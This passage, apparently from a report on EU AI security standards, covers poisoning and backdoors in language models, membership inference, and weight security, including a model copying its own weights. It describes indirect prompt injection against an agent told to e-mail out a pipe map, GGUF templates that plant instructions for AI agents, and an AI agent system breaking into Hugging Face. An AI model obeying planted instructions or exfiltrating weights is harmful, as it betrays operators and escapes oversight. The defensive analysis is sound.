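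Further training on clean data usually weakens a backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one brand over another in pretraining data, which shifted the preference of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the shift to 2.6 points. Souly and colleagues also saw a backdoor fade during further clean training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean data may do harm when it is mixed with poisoned data in the same training run, as in the work of Clarke and colleagues, but it seems to help when it comes afterwards.

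The surest remedy is to remove the poisoned examples and train again from a point before the model saw them. This requires finding the examples, and retraining a large model can be extremely expensive.

### What EN 304 223 would catch

ETSI admits in its standard that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so the standard relies heavily on records. The table compares the standard's main measures with the evidence.

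| Measure | Status | What it would catch | When | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document how the developer obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Required | Data from a source that later proves malicious | After someone reports the source | Poison that nobody reports |
| Record each page's web address and the date and time of collection | Recommended | Pages collected during a known attack | After a report | Which part of the page was false |
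| Check and clean data | Required | Odd wording, impossible values, known attack patterns | Before training and after some revisions | Poison that looks normal |
| Publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Required | A file that someone altered after release | When the recipient compares the hash | Poison the model had already learnt |
| Monitor performance and analyse logs | Recommended | General degradation, or odd behaviour once someone uses a trigger | During operation | A trigger that nobody has used yet |
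| Be able to restore a known good state | Recommended | Nothing, but it shortens recovery | After discovery | Poison older than the oldest clean copy |

The time of collection matters because the content at a web address can change. In the attack on image data sets, the same address held a genuine picture one year and possibly a poisoned one the next, so a developer could not tell from the address alone which version the model was trained on. Yet the address and time are only recommended. A developer could meet the requirement by writing that the data came from "a public web archive", and would then be unable to check whether the data included a reported page.

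A hash of each item would be stronger evidence, and Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes for data sets. The standard explicitly requires them only for model components. Its general duty to track and authenticate assets could include training data, but the standard does not specify how to do this. Hashes also cannot expose an image that was already false when the curator computed its hash, because every later check would still match.

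To counter model poisoning, the security project OWASP advises developers to record checksums of the approved weights straight after training and to check the weights against them before deployment and at each update. OWASP's *Development-time threats* also recommends watching for unexpected changes in the loss during training. The checksum comparison would reveal a change to the hospitals' model inside their own systems. Published hashes might not reveal it if nobody at the hospitals checked them. The comparison would not detect a manipulated update from a dishonest hospital in federated learning, because the approved weights would already include that update.

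The duty to check data specifies neither a minimum detection rate nor a method. A provider could meet it with a filter that catches nearly all poisoned examples or almost none, depending on the attack. This is partly unavoidable, since no one can guarantee a detection rate against unknown attacks. But the standard could require developers to report which attacks they tested their filter against and how many poisoned examples remained.

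ETSI also requires developers to repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or through continuous learning. The findings on diluted poison suggest also repeating them when new data is added to an archive that has already passed inspection. If the software company buys a clean set of pressure readings and adds it to such an archive, the combination could activate poison that neither part would have triggered alone. The standard does not list this case, and a developer who checked only the new readings would find nothing wrong.

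ETSI suggests rate limits for a model's interface partly to prevent rapid poisoning. This makes sense for a system that learns from its users. However, if an attack needs only a few hundred examples, an attacker could stay under the limit by submitting them over several weeks.

### Clauses 10.1, 10.2 and 11.4 of prEN 18282

Clause 10.1 of prEN 18282 applies the AI Act's five functions to data poisoning, and clause 10.2 applies them to model poisoning. Clause 11.4 adds poisoning resistance testing. The hospitals' marked scans illustrate what a provider would need under clause 10.1, although the measures here are examples, not quotations from the draft.

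To prevent the attack, the provider could let only named radiologists change labels. To detect it, a second radiologist could label a random sample again. The size of the sample matters a great deal. If 250 of a million scans have false labels, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of containing even one:

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

To have a 95% chance of finding a false label, the radiologist would have to check about 12,000 scans, and would then have to recognise that one label as part of an attack rather than an ordinary mistake. The number 250 comes from language models, so an image model may need more or less poison, but the calculation shows why small spot checks are weak evidence of clean data. Spot checks would also miss poison such as the number lists, in which every example is correct.

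The response would be to replace the model with an earlier one. Resolving the problem would mean removing the false scans and retraining. To control the damage, a radiologist could read every scan that the model labels as healthy. This works even if all the other measures fail, but it removes much of the benefit of having the model.

The CEN-CENELEC draft is weak on the timing of detection. According to a note in the draft, detection can take place during training, deployment or operation, so a provider might argue that monitoring in operation is enough. That may be true for general degradation, but an attack that uses a hidden trigger could go unnoticed until the model misses a patient's tumour.

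Clause 10.2 follows the same five steps, and its heading for the last one adds "Impact limitation". The separation from clause 10.1 is useful because checks on data would not find weights that someone has changed directly. But a provider who discovers a backdoor may not know how it got there. The trigger in the tumour model would look the same whether it came from false scans, a manipulated update or a downloaded model that was already compromised. The provider would have to follow both clauses until the cause was clear. Fine-tuning data counts as training data in the draft's definitions, so poisoned examples added at that stage fall under clause 10.1, even if the company did not train the original model.

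Clause 11.4 on testing could make the greatest difference, but it takes up less than a page. There are several subclauses on adversarial testing but none on poisoning resistance. The research suggests that, in a convincing test, the provider would add a known set of harmless test poisons to a copy of the data, measure how many the filters caught, and train a model on the remaining data to see whether it learnt the planted behaviour. The provider should vary the number of poisoned examples as well as their percentage, and should test the final mixture of data, because a test on the poisoned part alone would have given the German number lists a perfect score.

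Such a test requires at least one extra training run, which is probably affordable for the pressure software but would not be for a large language model. Testing on a smaller model is cheaper and has some support from Souly and colleagues, who found similar thresholds across model sizes. However, Draganov and colleagues found that their attack affected more of its targets in larger models, so a small model could make the data look safer than it is. Under the draft, a provider who can't afford a full test may justify an alternative, and the assessor would then need to ask how well results from the small model apply to the real one.

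### Advice from national authorities

AESIA's guide gives providers more specific instructions than either standard. It is not binding and dates from December 2025, before the AI Act's amendments. It lists controls for each weakness, and several of them can now be compared with test results.

The guide recommends statistical methods for finding outliers, including Isolation Forest. Draganov and colleagues tried this method among others, and their attack still succeeded in 32% to 76% of tests after filtering. Outlier detection remains worthwhile against cruder attacks. AESIA sensibly warns providers to investigate outliers before deleting them, because a scan of a very rare tumour may look as unusual as a poisoned scan.

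Another recommended method measures how each batch of data affects the model's accuracy and rejects batches that reduce it. This should work against poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but it would probably miss a hidden trigger, since accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same, as it did in the voice-command tests.

AESIA suggests looking for triggers with STRIP, which disturbs an input in a controlled way and measures how much the result varies. If the hospitals' model kept classifying a scan as "healthy" while someone altered everything but one corner, that corner might contain a trigger. The guide's example is a system that records employees' attendance from biometric data. An insider might swap labels so that the system mistakes one person for another, so the provider uses STRIP and also compares each label with those of similar examples.

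Given Souly's results, the most interesting suggestion is bagging, in which a provider trains several models on different random parts of the data and combines their answers. If each of ten models used a different tenth of the data, 250 poisoned documents would amount to about 25 per model, well below the 100 that were too few in the experiments. An attacker could plant more, and the smaller training sets might reduce accuracy. Bagging is realistic for a system like the pressure software, but hardly for a large language model.

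AESIA expects the provider to list the weaknesses of the training data in the user manual, with the control for each. This helps a utility decide how far to trust its software, but a very detailed list could also help an attacker, so the provider should keep such a list out of public versions of the manual. Deployers normally only have to follow the instructions, but if the utility carries out the last stage of training itself, or the system keeps learning from its sensors, AESIA's guide applies all the provider's data controls to the utility as well.

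The European standard draws on German advice indirectly. ETSI cites the guide by Germany's BSI as a reference for the standard's principles on secure design, human responsibility, protection of assets and monitoring, but not for the principle on documenting data. It lists no separate guide by France's ANSSI.

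## Access control for data, pipelines and model weights

Access control determines who can do what with data, software and machines. Some attacks on the hospitals' tumour model would need only an account with too many rights, such as a contractor's login that still works after the contract has ended. EU rules cover access control for staff accounts and administrators in detail. They provide much less detail on attackers with only an ordinary customer's access and on AI systems with their own access rights.

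### Identities and rights in a training pipeline

A user first identifies herself, for example with a user name. Authentication checks that claim using a password, a cryptographic key or some other proof. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two different kinds of proof, so a stolen password is not enough. Authorisation then decides whether the user may perform a particular action on a particular file, and logging records the request and the result. In the European Commission's rules for its own information systems, the process starts with registration, which links a user name to a user. A mistake at registration undermines all the later steps because the software will authenticate the wrong person.

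Programs need identities too. The table shows how the hospitals might divide the rights in their pipeline.

| User | Needs to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Add scans and correct records | Replace the finished weights |
| Researcher | Read pseudonymised scans and start training runs | Change labels or export scans |
| Automated training job | Read one approved version of the data and write one new model | Alter the data or reach the internet |
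| Doctor at an outside clinic | Send a scan and receive a result | See the weights, the archive or other clinics' scans |

Access rights for the automated job are the easiest to get wrong. An engineer in a hurry may run the job under her own account, which gives it all her rights, and a malicious software library inside it could then delete the archive. Least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access a task needs, would limit the damage to one faulty model. Separation of duties adds a second check. If one person corrects labels and another approves the data for training, anyone trying to poison the data has to deceive or recruit both.

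With role-based access, an administrator attaches rights to a role such as "researcher" and assigns people to it. This is easy to understand and audit, but the number of roles grows quickly. Four roles in three hospitals with ten projects could require 120 separate combinations. Attribute-based access, which ISO/IEC 20547-4 recommends for large data systems, replaces them with rules that software applies to each request:

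Allow if role = researcher, and the scan's project = the user's project, and today's date ≤ the project's end date

This rule ends a researcher's access on time without anyone having to remember to revoke it. However, it fails if nobody enters the correct end date, and an auditor has to test every user against every rule to find out who can open a particular scan. The hospitals could reasonably use roles for the broad divisions and attributes for projects and dates.

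### The rules for cloud and data-centre providers

The access control chapter in the annex to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 requires providers to assign access rights according to need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties. Providers must keep a register of the rights they grant, log changes to them, and adjust them when someone leaves or changes jobs. They must also limit the scope and duration of access for visitors and suppliers.

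Every user identity must belong to a single person, and systems need unique identities as well. Shared accounts require explicit approval and documentation, because it is hard to tell from the logs which person used them.

Administrators face stricter rules. They need strong authentication and a separate account that they use only for administration, on systems that serve no other purpose. This separation should keep an attacker from gaining control of the whole platform if an engineer opens a malicious e-mail attachment.

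Other duties give providers more discretion. They must use multi-factor authentication "where appropriate", depending on the sensitivity of what the user wants to access. They must review access rights at "planned intervals", but they choose the interval, which could be three years. They must also change credentials at intervals they set in advance. Many security specialists now advise against this for passwords because people tend to choose predictable variations. Regular changes make more sense for the keys that automated jobs use, since a stolen key might otherwise work for years without anyone noticing.

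These rules cover the provider's own systems, not the accounts that the hospitals give their staff.

### Separate environments and confidential weights

ETSI EN 304 223 applies to the people who build and run the AI system itself. It requires them to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" to secure interfaces, models, data and pipelines. A developer could satisfy the literal wording by identifying measures without introducing them, although an assessor would presumably expect both.

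The requirement on separate environments is more concrete. Developers must create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. Training data from non-public sources may be present only in the training and development environments. Under this rule, the hospitals could not keep a copy of their archive on the server that answers doctors' queries, so an intruder there might steal the model but would not find the scans.

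The rule is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning from live data. If the water utility's pressure software did this, the same sensor readings would be both operating data and training data, so it would be very hard to keep them out of the operating environment. The utility could send the readings to a separate machine for training and delete the operating copy as soon as the software no longer needed it, but it is unclear from the standard whether that would be enough.

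ETSI requires only "proportionate" protection for model weights that could be confidential. That is reasonable for a baseline that applies to small companies as well as large ones, but it doesn't help developers decide how much protection a very valuable model needs.

### Leaks that need no break-in

A customer with a valid account can sometimes copy a model that access control was supposed to protect. In this attack, called model extraction, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. The copy may be less accurate than the original, but it costs much less to develop, and the attacker can use it to prepare adversarial examples in private.

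The rate limits that ETSI suggests for interfaces can slow an attacker who tries to copy a model by querying it. Suppose an attacker needs a million answers to copy the tumour model. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, this would take 1,000 days from one account but only ten days from 100 accounts. The limit therefore depends on a registration process that lets the hospitals detect when one customer holds many accounts.

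Model inversion reveals features of the training data. One method starts with a random image and changes it step by step, keeping each change that makes the model more confident in a chosen answer. For the answer "tumour", the result would probably be a blurred average of many patients' scans. The method is much more dangerous when used on a face-recognition model, because each answer stands for one person.

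SBA Research's *Trustworthy AI* (2025) defines membership inference as determining whether a specific record was part of the training data. If all the scans came from a cancer clinic, knowing that a woman's scan was among them would reveal that she had been a patient there. The attack works because models usually fit the examples they were trained on slightly better than new ones. An open textbook from eCampusOntario describes several versions. The simplest uses the model's confidence scores, while others train "shadow models" on similar data to learn how a model responds to examples it was trained on. Some need only the model's final answer, so hiding the confidence scores would not be enough to protect the hospitals.

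### Measuring the leak

Membership advantage is a common measure of how well such an attack works:

Membership advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 patients whose scans were in the training data and 1,000 whose scans were not. The attack labels 620 of the first group and 410 of the second as members of the training data. The attack's advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21. An advantage of 0 means the attack is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right.

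This average can mislead in both directions. If the 1,000 members are among 100,000 patients in a region, the attack would correctly identify 620 of them but wrongly flag about 40,590 others, so only 1.5% of the patients it flags would be members. A second attack, with a true-positive rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, has an advantage of just 0.0199. Yet it would flag 20 members and about ten others, so it would be right about two times out of three. The second attack is much worse for those 20 patients, so a test report should also give the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

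Evidence on large language models is mixed. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than chance, but in realistic settings its probability of ranking a random training text above a random text outside the training data stayed below 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained only once on each text, among billions of words, has little opportunity to memorise it. The result is less reassuring for the tumour model, because developers often train repeatedly on a small medical archive.

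### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result of training. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the model would have been almost as likely to turn out the same way without the record. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers typically achieve this by capping each example's effect on the weights at every training step and then adding random noise.

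The guarantee holds against any attack, including those not yet invented. If δ is negligible, membership advantage can't exceed (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1), which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.76 for ε = 2. At ε = 8 the limit is above 0.99, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may fall far short of the limit. The guarantee is particularly useful against attacks like the second one above. With ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.01% could have a true-positive rate of at most about 0.027%, so it would correctly identify fewer than one of the 1,000 members on average.

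Differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more at settings strict enough to give meaningful protection. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, because a model prevented from depending much on any single scan will struggle to learn a tumour that appears in only three. In a diagnostic tool, this could harm more patients than a privacy attack would. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google found no sign that the model had memorised training text, but judged it roughly as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

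The protection also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers any single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything one person wrote. If the hospitals protected each scan with ε = 1, a patient with 20 scans would have a guarantee of only ε = 20, which is almost no protection. Differential privacy also does not prevent model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model itself.

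A sensible developer would therefore measure the leak before trying to reduce it. In June 2025 the French data protection authority CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital-regulation experts at PEReN and a research project led by the institute Inria began building PANAME, a tool that will run tests that try to extract data from AI models or re-identify people. In March 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try it. Common tests would help the hospitals and a regulator compare results, which is difficult when each developer designs its own attack.

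### Clause 10.4 of prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for high-risk systems covers these leaks in clause 10.4, on confidentiality attacks. These attacks include extracting proprietary details such as system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a language model. The draft also defines "model input theft", in which someone obtains what other users send to the model, which for the outside clinics would be their patients' scans.

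The clause covers the same five functions as the clauses on poisoning. To prevent membership inference, the hospitals could train with differential privacy or return a diagnosis without a score. They could detect extraction by looking for accounts that send thousands of slightly different scans, and respond by suspending those accounts. Resolving the problem is much harder than it is for poisoning, because retraining produces a model that leaks less but does not erase what the attacker already knows. For control, the hospitals could reduce the harm in advance by removing from the archive any details the model does not need, such as exact ages.

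Some of these measures change the model and others don't, a distinction ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* makes for both model stealing and data extraction. A company that rents a model can use only the measures that don't change it.

The testing clause, 11.6, is less than a page long. A good test would state how many queries are allowed and report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as well as the average. EN 304 223 is weaker because it only recommends that developers check whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model or its training data.

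### Guarding the weights of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk but does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code on general-purpose AI, requires developers who sign it to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", taking into account the model's current and expected capabilities.

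Under the measures listed in an appendix, the developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device outside its control. It encrypts stored weights with at least 256-bit security and decrypts them only into memory that does not retain data. Only named people and programs get access, and the developer checks the list at least every six months. The rules for cloud providers set no fixed limit of this kind.

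Output limits are one of the more effective measures against theft of model weights because the weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. An intruder who could send out one gigabyte per second would have a full copy in about 33 minutes. At one megabyte per second, it would take 23 days, which gives the security team a realistic chance to notice. Output limits do not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the developer must also restrict physical access to its data centres and inspect them regularly.

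The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. Signatories must run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere, and must check training data for signs of tampering. They must also background-check employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights.

A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in a report to the AI Office. The report must also explain how the measures meet the Security Goal and how far they follow recognised guidance. The Commission's example of such guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, which describes five security levels.

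| RAND level | Attackers the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber organisations |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations |

The attackers the Code names correspond roughly to level 3. It covers state attackers only if a developer "expects" them, and it does not require any particular level.

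There is a case for leaving it this way, because fixed levels would go out of date and protection against the most capable states is very expensive. RAND itself concluded that such protection would take significantly more investment over several years. Strict isolation also slows research, since engineers have to work with the weights every day. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. It thought this minimum standard might shape expectations worldwide.

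The case against letting developers decide which attackers to expect is that leaving out states saves a company money and can let it work faster than a more careful competitor. Yet it is hard to see how a leading developer could honestly leave them out, because a foreign intelligence service has an obvious reason to steal its model and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The checks are also weaker than they look. Independent security reviews are a measure for cases in which "internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer is the first to judge whether it is. Confidential computing, which would protect weights while the model runs, is required only "as appropriate".

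The Code seems adequate against criminals and dishonest employees if developers apply it fully, but it gives little assurance against attacks by states. The Commission could improve this by requiring developers of the most capable models to include state attackers in the Security Goal or explain why they have not. This would not require adopting RAND's whole scale.

Another gap is that the security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly available weights. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model, but less sense for sabotage, because an intruder who planted a backdoor in the weaker model could still harm everyone who uses it. The exemption also covers more models as open models improve, and the text gives no method for comparing two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. Article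 55 contains no such exemption, so a developer that relied on the exemption and suffered an attack could still have to defend its security to the AI Office.

### Agents that hold access rights

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools such as e-mail, databases or a web browser, so it needs access rights. Rick Caccia, head of the security company WitnessAI, said in an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that the question moves "from what a model can say to what a system can do".

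Suppose the water utility gives an agent access to maintenance reports, a map of the pipe network and an e-mail account, so that it can answer contractors' questions. Someone sends in a report that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to e-mail the map to an outside address. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, does not require a stolen password. Ordinary access control would allow both steps, because the agent is permitted to read the map and send e-mail.

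SBA Research attributes the weakness to the fact that language models process all text as a single sequence, with no firm rule separating an operator's instructions from a sentence in a document. Training and filters can make attacks less likely to succeed, but the utility should assume that some will succeed and limit what an affected agent can do.

Least privilege helps, though the agent's task may require both the map and e-mail. The utility could limit the agent to rights that the person asking also has, so that a contractor working in one district could never obtain the map of another. It could also restrict replies to known addresses and have staff approve every message that leaves the company, but people who approve hundreds of harmless messages soon stop reading them. The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a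 way to send information out. Removing any one of these would stop the theft of the map but not an instruction to delete it, so the agent should not have the right to delete the map.

EN 304 223 requires developers and system operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. This is probably the standard's most useful provision for AI agents. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but has no separate provision on it, so developers have to rely on the general duties to check inputs and withstand attacks.

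If a cloud provider uses agents, the implementing regulation's rule on unique identities should prevent them from using an employee's account. The logs would then show which agent sent the map, but not necessarily whether an employee or a malicious document had prompted it to do so. To find out, the provider would also have to record what the agent read before acting.

Clause 10.6 of the draft prEN 18282 deals with threats to generative models in about a page, with no separate subclauses for the five functions. The Code of Practice lists special communication protocols, incident monitoring and ways to identify models as examples of measures for agents, but signatories can choose others.

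*AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) notes that separate committees are writing the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act and for AI cybersecurity, without formal coordination or a published comparison of their requirements. An agent's login is a conventional security matter and a hostile document is specific to AI, so each committee could leave the other to cover how the two interact. The paper also predicted that agent providers would face enforceable duties without finished standards from about mid-2026 to late 2027. The postponement of the high-risk rules has since made this gap less serious, and for now the main new duty for most agent products is reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act.

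ENISA's July 2026 note deals mainly with attackers who use AI and gives companies less guidance on the access rights of their own agents. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI gave more specific advice in August 2025, in joint design principles for systems based on language models. The principles apply "zero trust", under which no user or component gets access merely because it is already inside the system. The agencies recommend least privilege, isolation, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and monitoring, and advise against letting such systems make critical decisions without human oversight.

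The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced a standard for controlling agents in September 2026. The standard has no legal force in Europe. However, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a sister project contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 through an official partnership, so its drafting committee could still draw on OWASP's work if it decides to expand the clause on generative models.

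## Supply-chain security

An attacker who can't get past a company's access controls can attack one of its suppliers instead. The software company in the water example downloaded an open-weight model, trained it on rented machines and built the product from open-source packages, so it has many suppliers. If someone tampers with the model or a package before it reaches the company, the company will install the malicious version itself.

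### What the pressure software takes from others

The utility supplied the sensor readings, but the open-weight model's developer trained the model on other data sets, which the company may never see. The company added software packages, ready-made code for tasks such as reading files or training models. Packages often install further packages automatically, so a team that chooses 20 may end up running several hundred. The company also depends on cloud services, chips and the chips' built-in software, which it can hardly inspect.

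Poisoned data can affect every model trained on it, and a backdoor in a model can survive when other companies adapt the model. A malicious package can run on every machine that installs it.

A compromise can also spread from one supplier to another. Software projects use automated build systems to test code and publish new versions, and these systems often hold the publishing keys. An attacker who uses one compromised project to steal another project's key can release a malicious version of the second project under its real name.

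### Model files that run code

Many developers save models in the programming language Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to almost any function on the machine. If a company opened a malicious pickle file, the attacker's code could steal its passwords before the model produced any answers.

A newer format, Safetensors, avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, but pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (2025) studied Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that downloads of pickle models were still rising. Repositories that offered both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month, although many users presumably loaded the safer version.

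A safe format does not help if the program that loads the model is faulty. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library used mainly with image generators. An attacker could use them to run code on any machine that loaded a malicious repository.

GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer, has other weaknesses. Each file includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They had been downloaded 2,428 times, possibly by fewer people.

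In two of the models, the attacker had added a remote-control program for Windows after the weights, where loading software does not read. Days later, the attacker changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program. A second attacker's template reacted to a trigger phrase by inserting a false instruction for AI agents to download and run a script, so the attack could work without fooling a person.

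Safetensors files can't carry a hidden program in this way, because the loader rejects any file with data left over. But models in that format keep the same kind of chat template in a separate file, which an attacker could still change.

Five malicious models among 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This rate is only partly reassuring because the scan did not test for poisoned weights and a single popular repository can reach many people. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May. It included a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows machines. Downloading the files did not infect a machine unless the user also ran the script.

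An intruder inside the platform could do more damage by changing genuine models. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and reached internal data sets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

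One of the best-documented attacks on an AI package began with Trivy, an open-source security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy in their build systems. The attackers got in by abusing an automated procedure on GitHub, which hosts Trivy's code (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*).

On 19 March 2026 the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for a tool that runs Trivy in build systems, according to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Projects set to use an older version could therefore receive the malicious code without changing anything. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign through JavaScript packages and another security scanner to LiteLLM, which it reached on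 24 March.

LiteLLM lets an application use models from many companies through one interface, so the machines that run it may hold access keys for several of those companies. Its build system ran the compromised Trivy, and the attackers obtained the right to publish on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. They released two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys. The malicious code in the second version ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

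PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the first user report to 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked the package just over an hour later, which limited the exposure to 2 hours and 32 minutes. In that time, the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. Since LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, this was a large share of the expected total:

119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152) ≈ 0.46

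PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations took the latest version automatically.

The damage is harder to measure. Mercor, an AI company, was the first confirmed victim to come forward, according to Hartman (2026). LiteLLM resumed releases after a forensic audit by the security firm Mandiant. Months later, analysts at two companies examined about 434,000 files that the attackers had apparently stolen during the wider campaign. One company linked the files to more than 2,500 organisations and the other to 2,488 corporate domains. The CyberSec Guru rightly warns against treating these figures as counts of victims, because finding a password in the files does not show that anyone used it. Deleting the package did not cancel the stolen passwords, so every affected organisation had to replace its own.

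The European Commission was also a victim of the Trivy compromise. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the Commission had received the malicious version of Trivy through normal software updates. The attackers obtained a key to part of the Commission's Amazon cloud on 19 March, and the first alerts came five days later.

A criminal group then published about 340 gigabytes of data from the service that hosts the EU's public websites. The data included names, e-mail addresses and some message content. It related to up to 71 users of the service, including at least 29 EU bodies other than the Commission. The attackers did not take any websites offline, and CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved on to the Commission's other cloud accounts.

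### What hashes, signatures and component lists prove

Several technical measures could have limited these attacks. The table shows what a user can conclude from each.

| Measure | What it proves | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone recorded the hash | That the file was harmless at that time |
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key approved the file | That the key's owner did so, or knew of every flaw |
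| Build attestation | Which source code and build system produced the file | That the code, data and build system were clean |
| Safe file format | The weight file contains no code that runs on loading | That the weights and accompanying files are safe |
| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier declared | That the list is complete or the components are safe |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in a project. A company that had locked an older version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious versions unless someone updated the lock file. Version labels alone are less secure because their owner or an intruder can point them at different code. CERT-EU therefore advises organisations to identify the tools in their GitHub build systems by hash.

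For the GGUF files with the hidden Windows program, a user who had recorded the hash of the first upload would have noticed the later change to the template. But the first upload already contained the program, and it would have passed the same hash check.

A supplier digitally signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check reveals whether someone altered the file after it was signed, but it does not protect against a thief who signs with the supplier's key. It also would not protect a user who trusts the wrong signer, such as the publisher of the imitation OpenAI model.

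The LiteLLM attackers used genuine publishing rights but bypassed the project's usual release procedure. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a method that replaces long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones and supports build attestations, so users can notice when a release did not come from the normal build system. LiteLLM adopted the method after the attack. An attacker who controls the build system could still produce a malicious release with a valid attestation.

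PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new version. This would easily have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Because the delay also holds back security fixes, PyPI advises combining it with vulnerability scanning, so that urgent updates can skip the wait. The delay works only if researchers or less cautious users find the malicious code in the meantime.

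Signing works for models too, and a signature over all of a model's files would reveal changes to the template as well as the weights. But suppose the open-weight model's developer unknowingly trained it on 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the developer then signs the finished model and publishes it in Safetensors, the software company's signature and hash checks will all succeed despite the backdoor.

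An independent team can sometimes verify ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the distributed program. This is rarely possible for a large model, because training is expensive and usually does not produce exactly the same weights twice.

A software bill of materials helps after an attack becomes known. When the LiteLLM attack became public, a company with good records could search them for the two malicious versions instead of asking every team. However, a list of the components in a product may leave out the tools that built it, such as Trivy. CERT-EU recommends a separate inventory of those tools.

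The two main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and data sets. A list for the pressure software could identify the open-weight model by its hash, give the period in which the utility collected the readings, and record the settings for further training. If researchers later found a backdoor in the model, the company could quickly identify every product based on it, but a vague entry for the training data would not help with poisoning.

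### Principle 7 of EN 304 223

ETSI's Principle 7, on the supply chain, first requires developers and system operators to follow "secure software supply chain processes" but does not specify them. A team could comply by using lock files and signature checks, or by doing much less.

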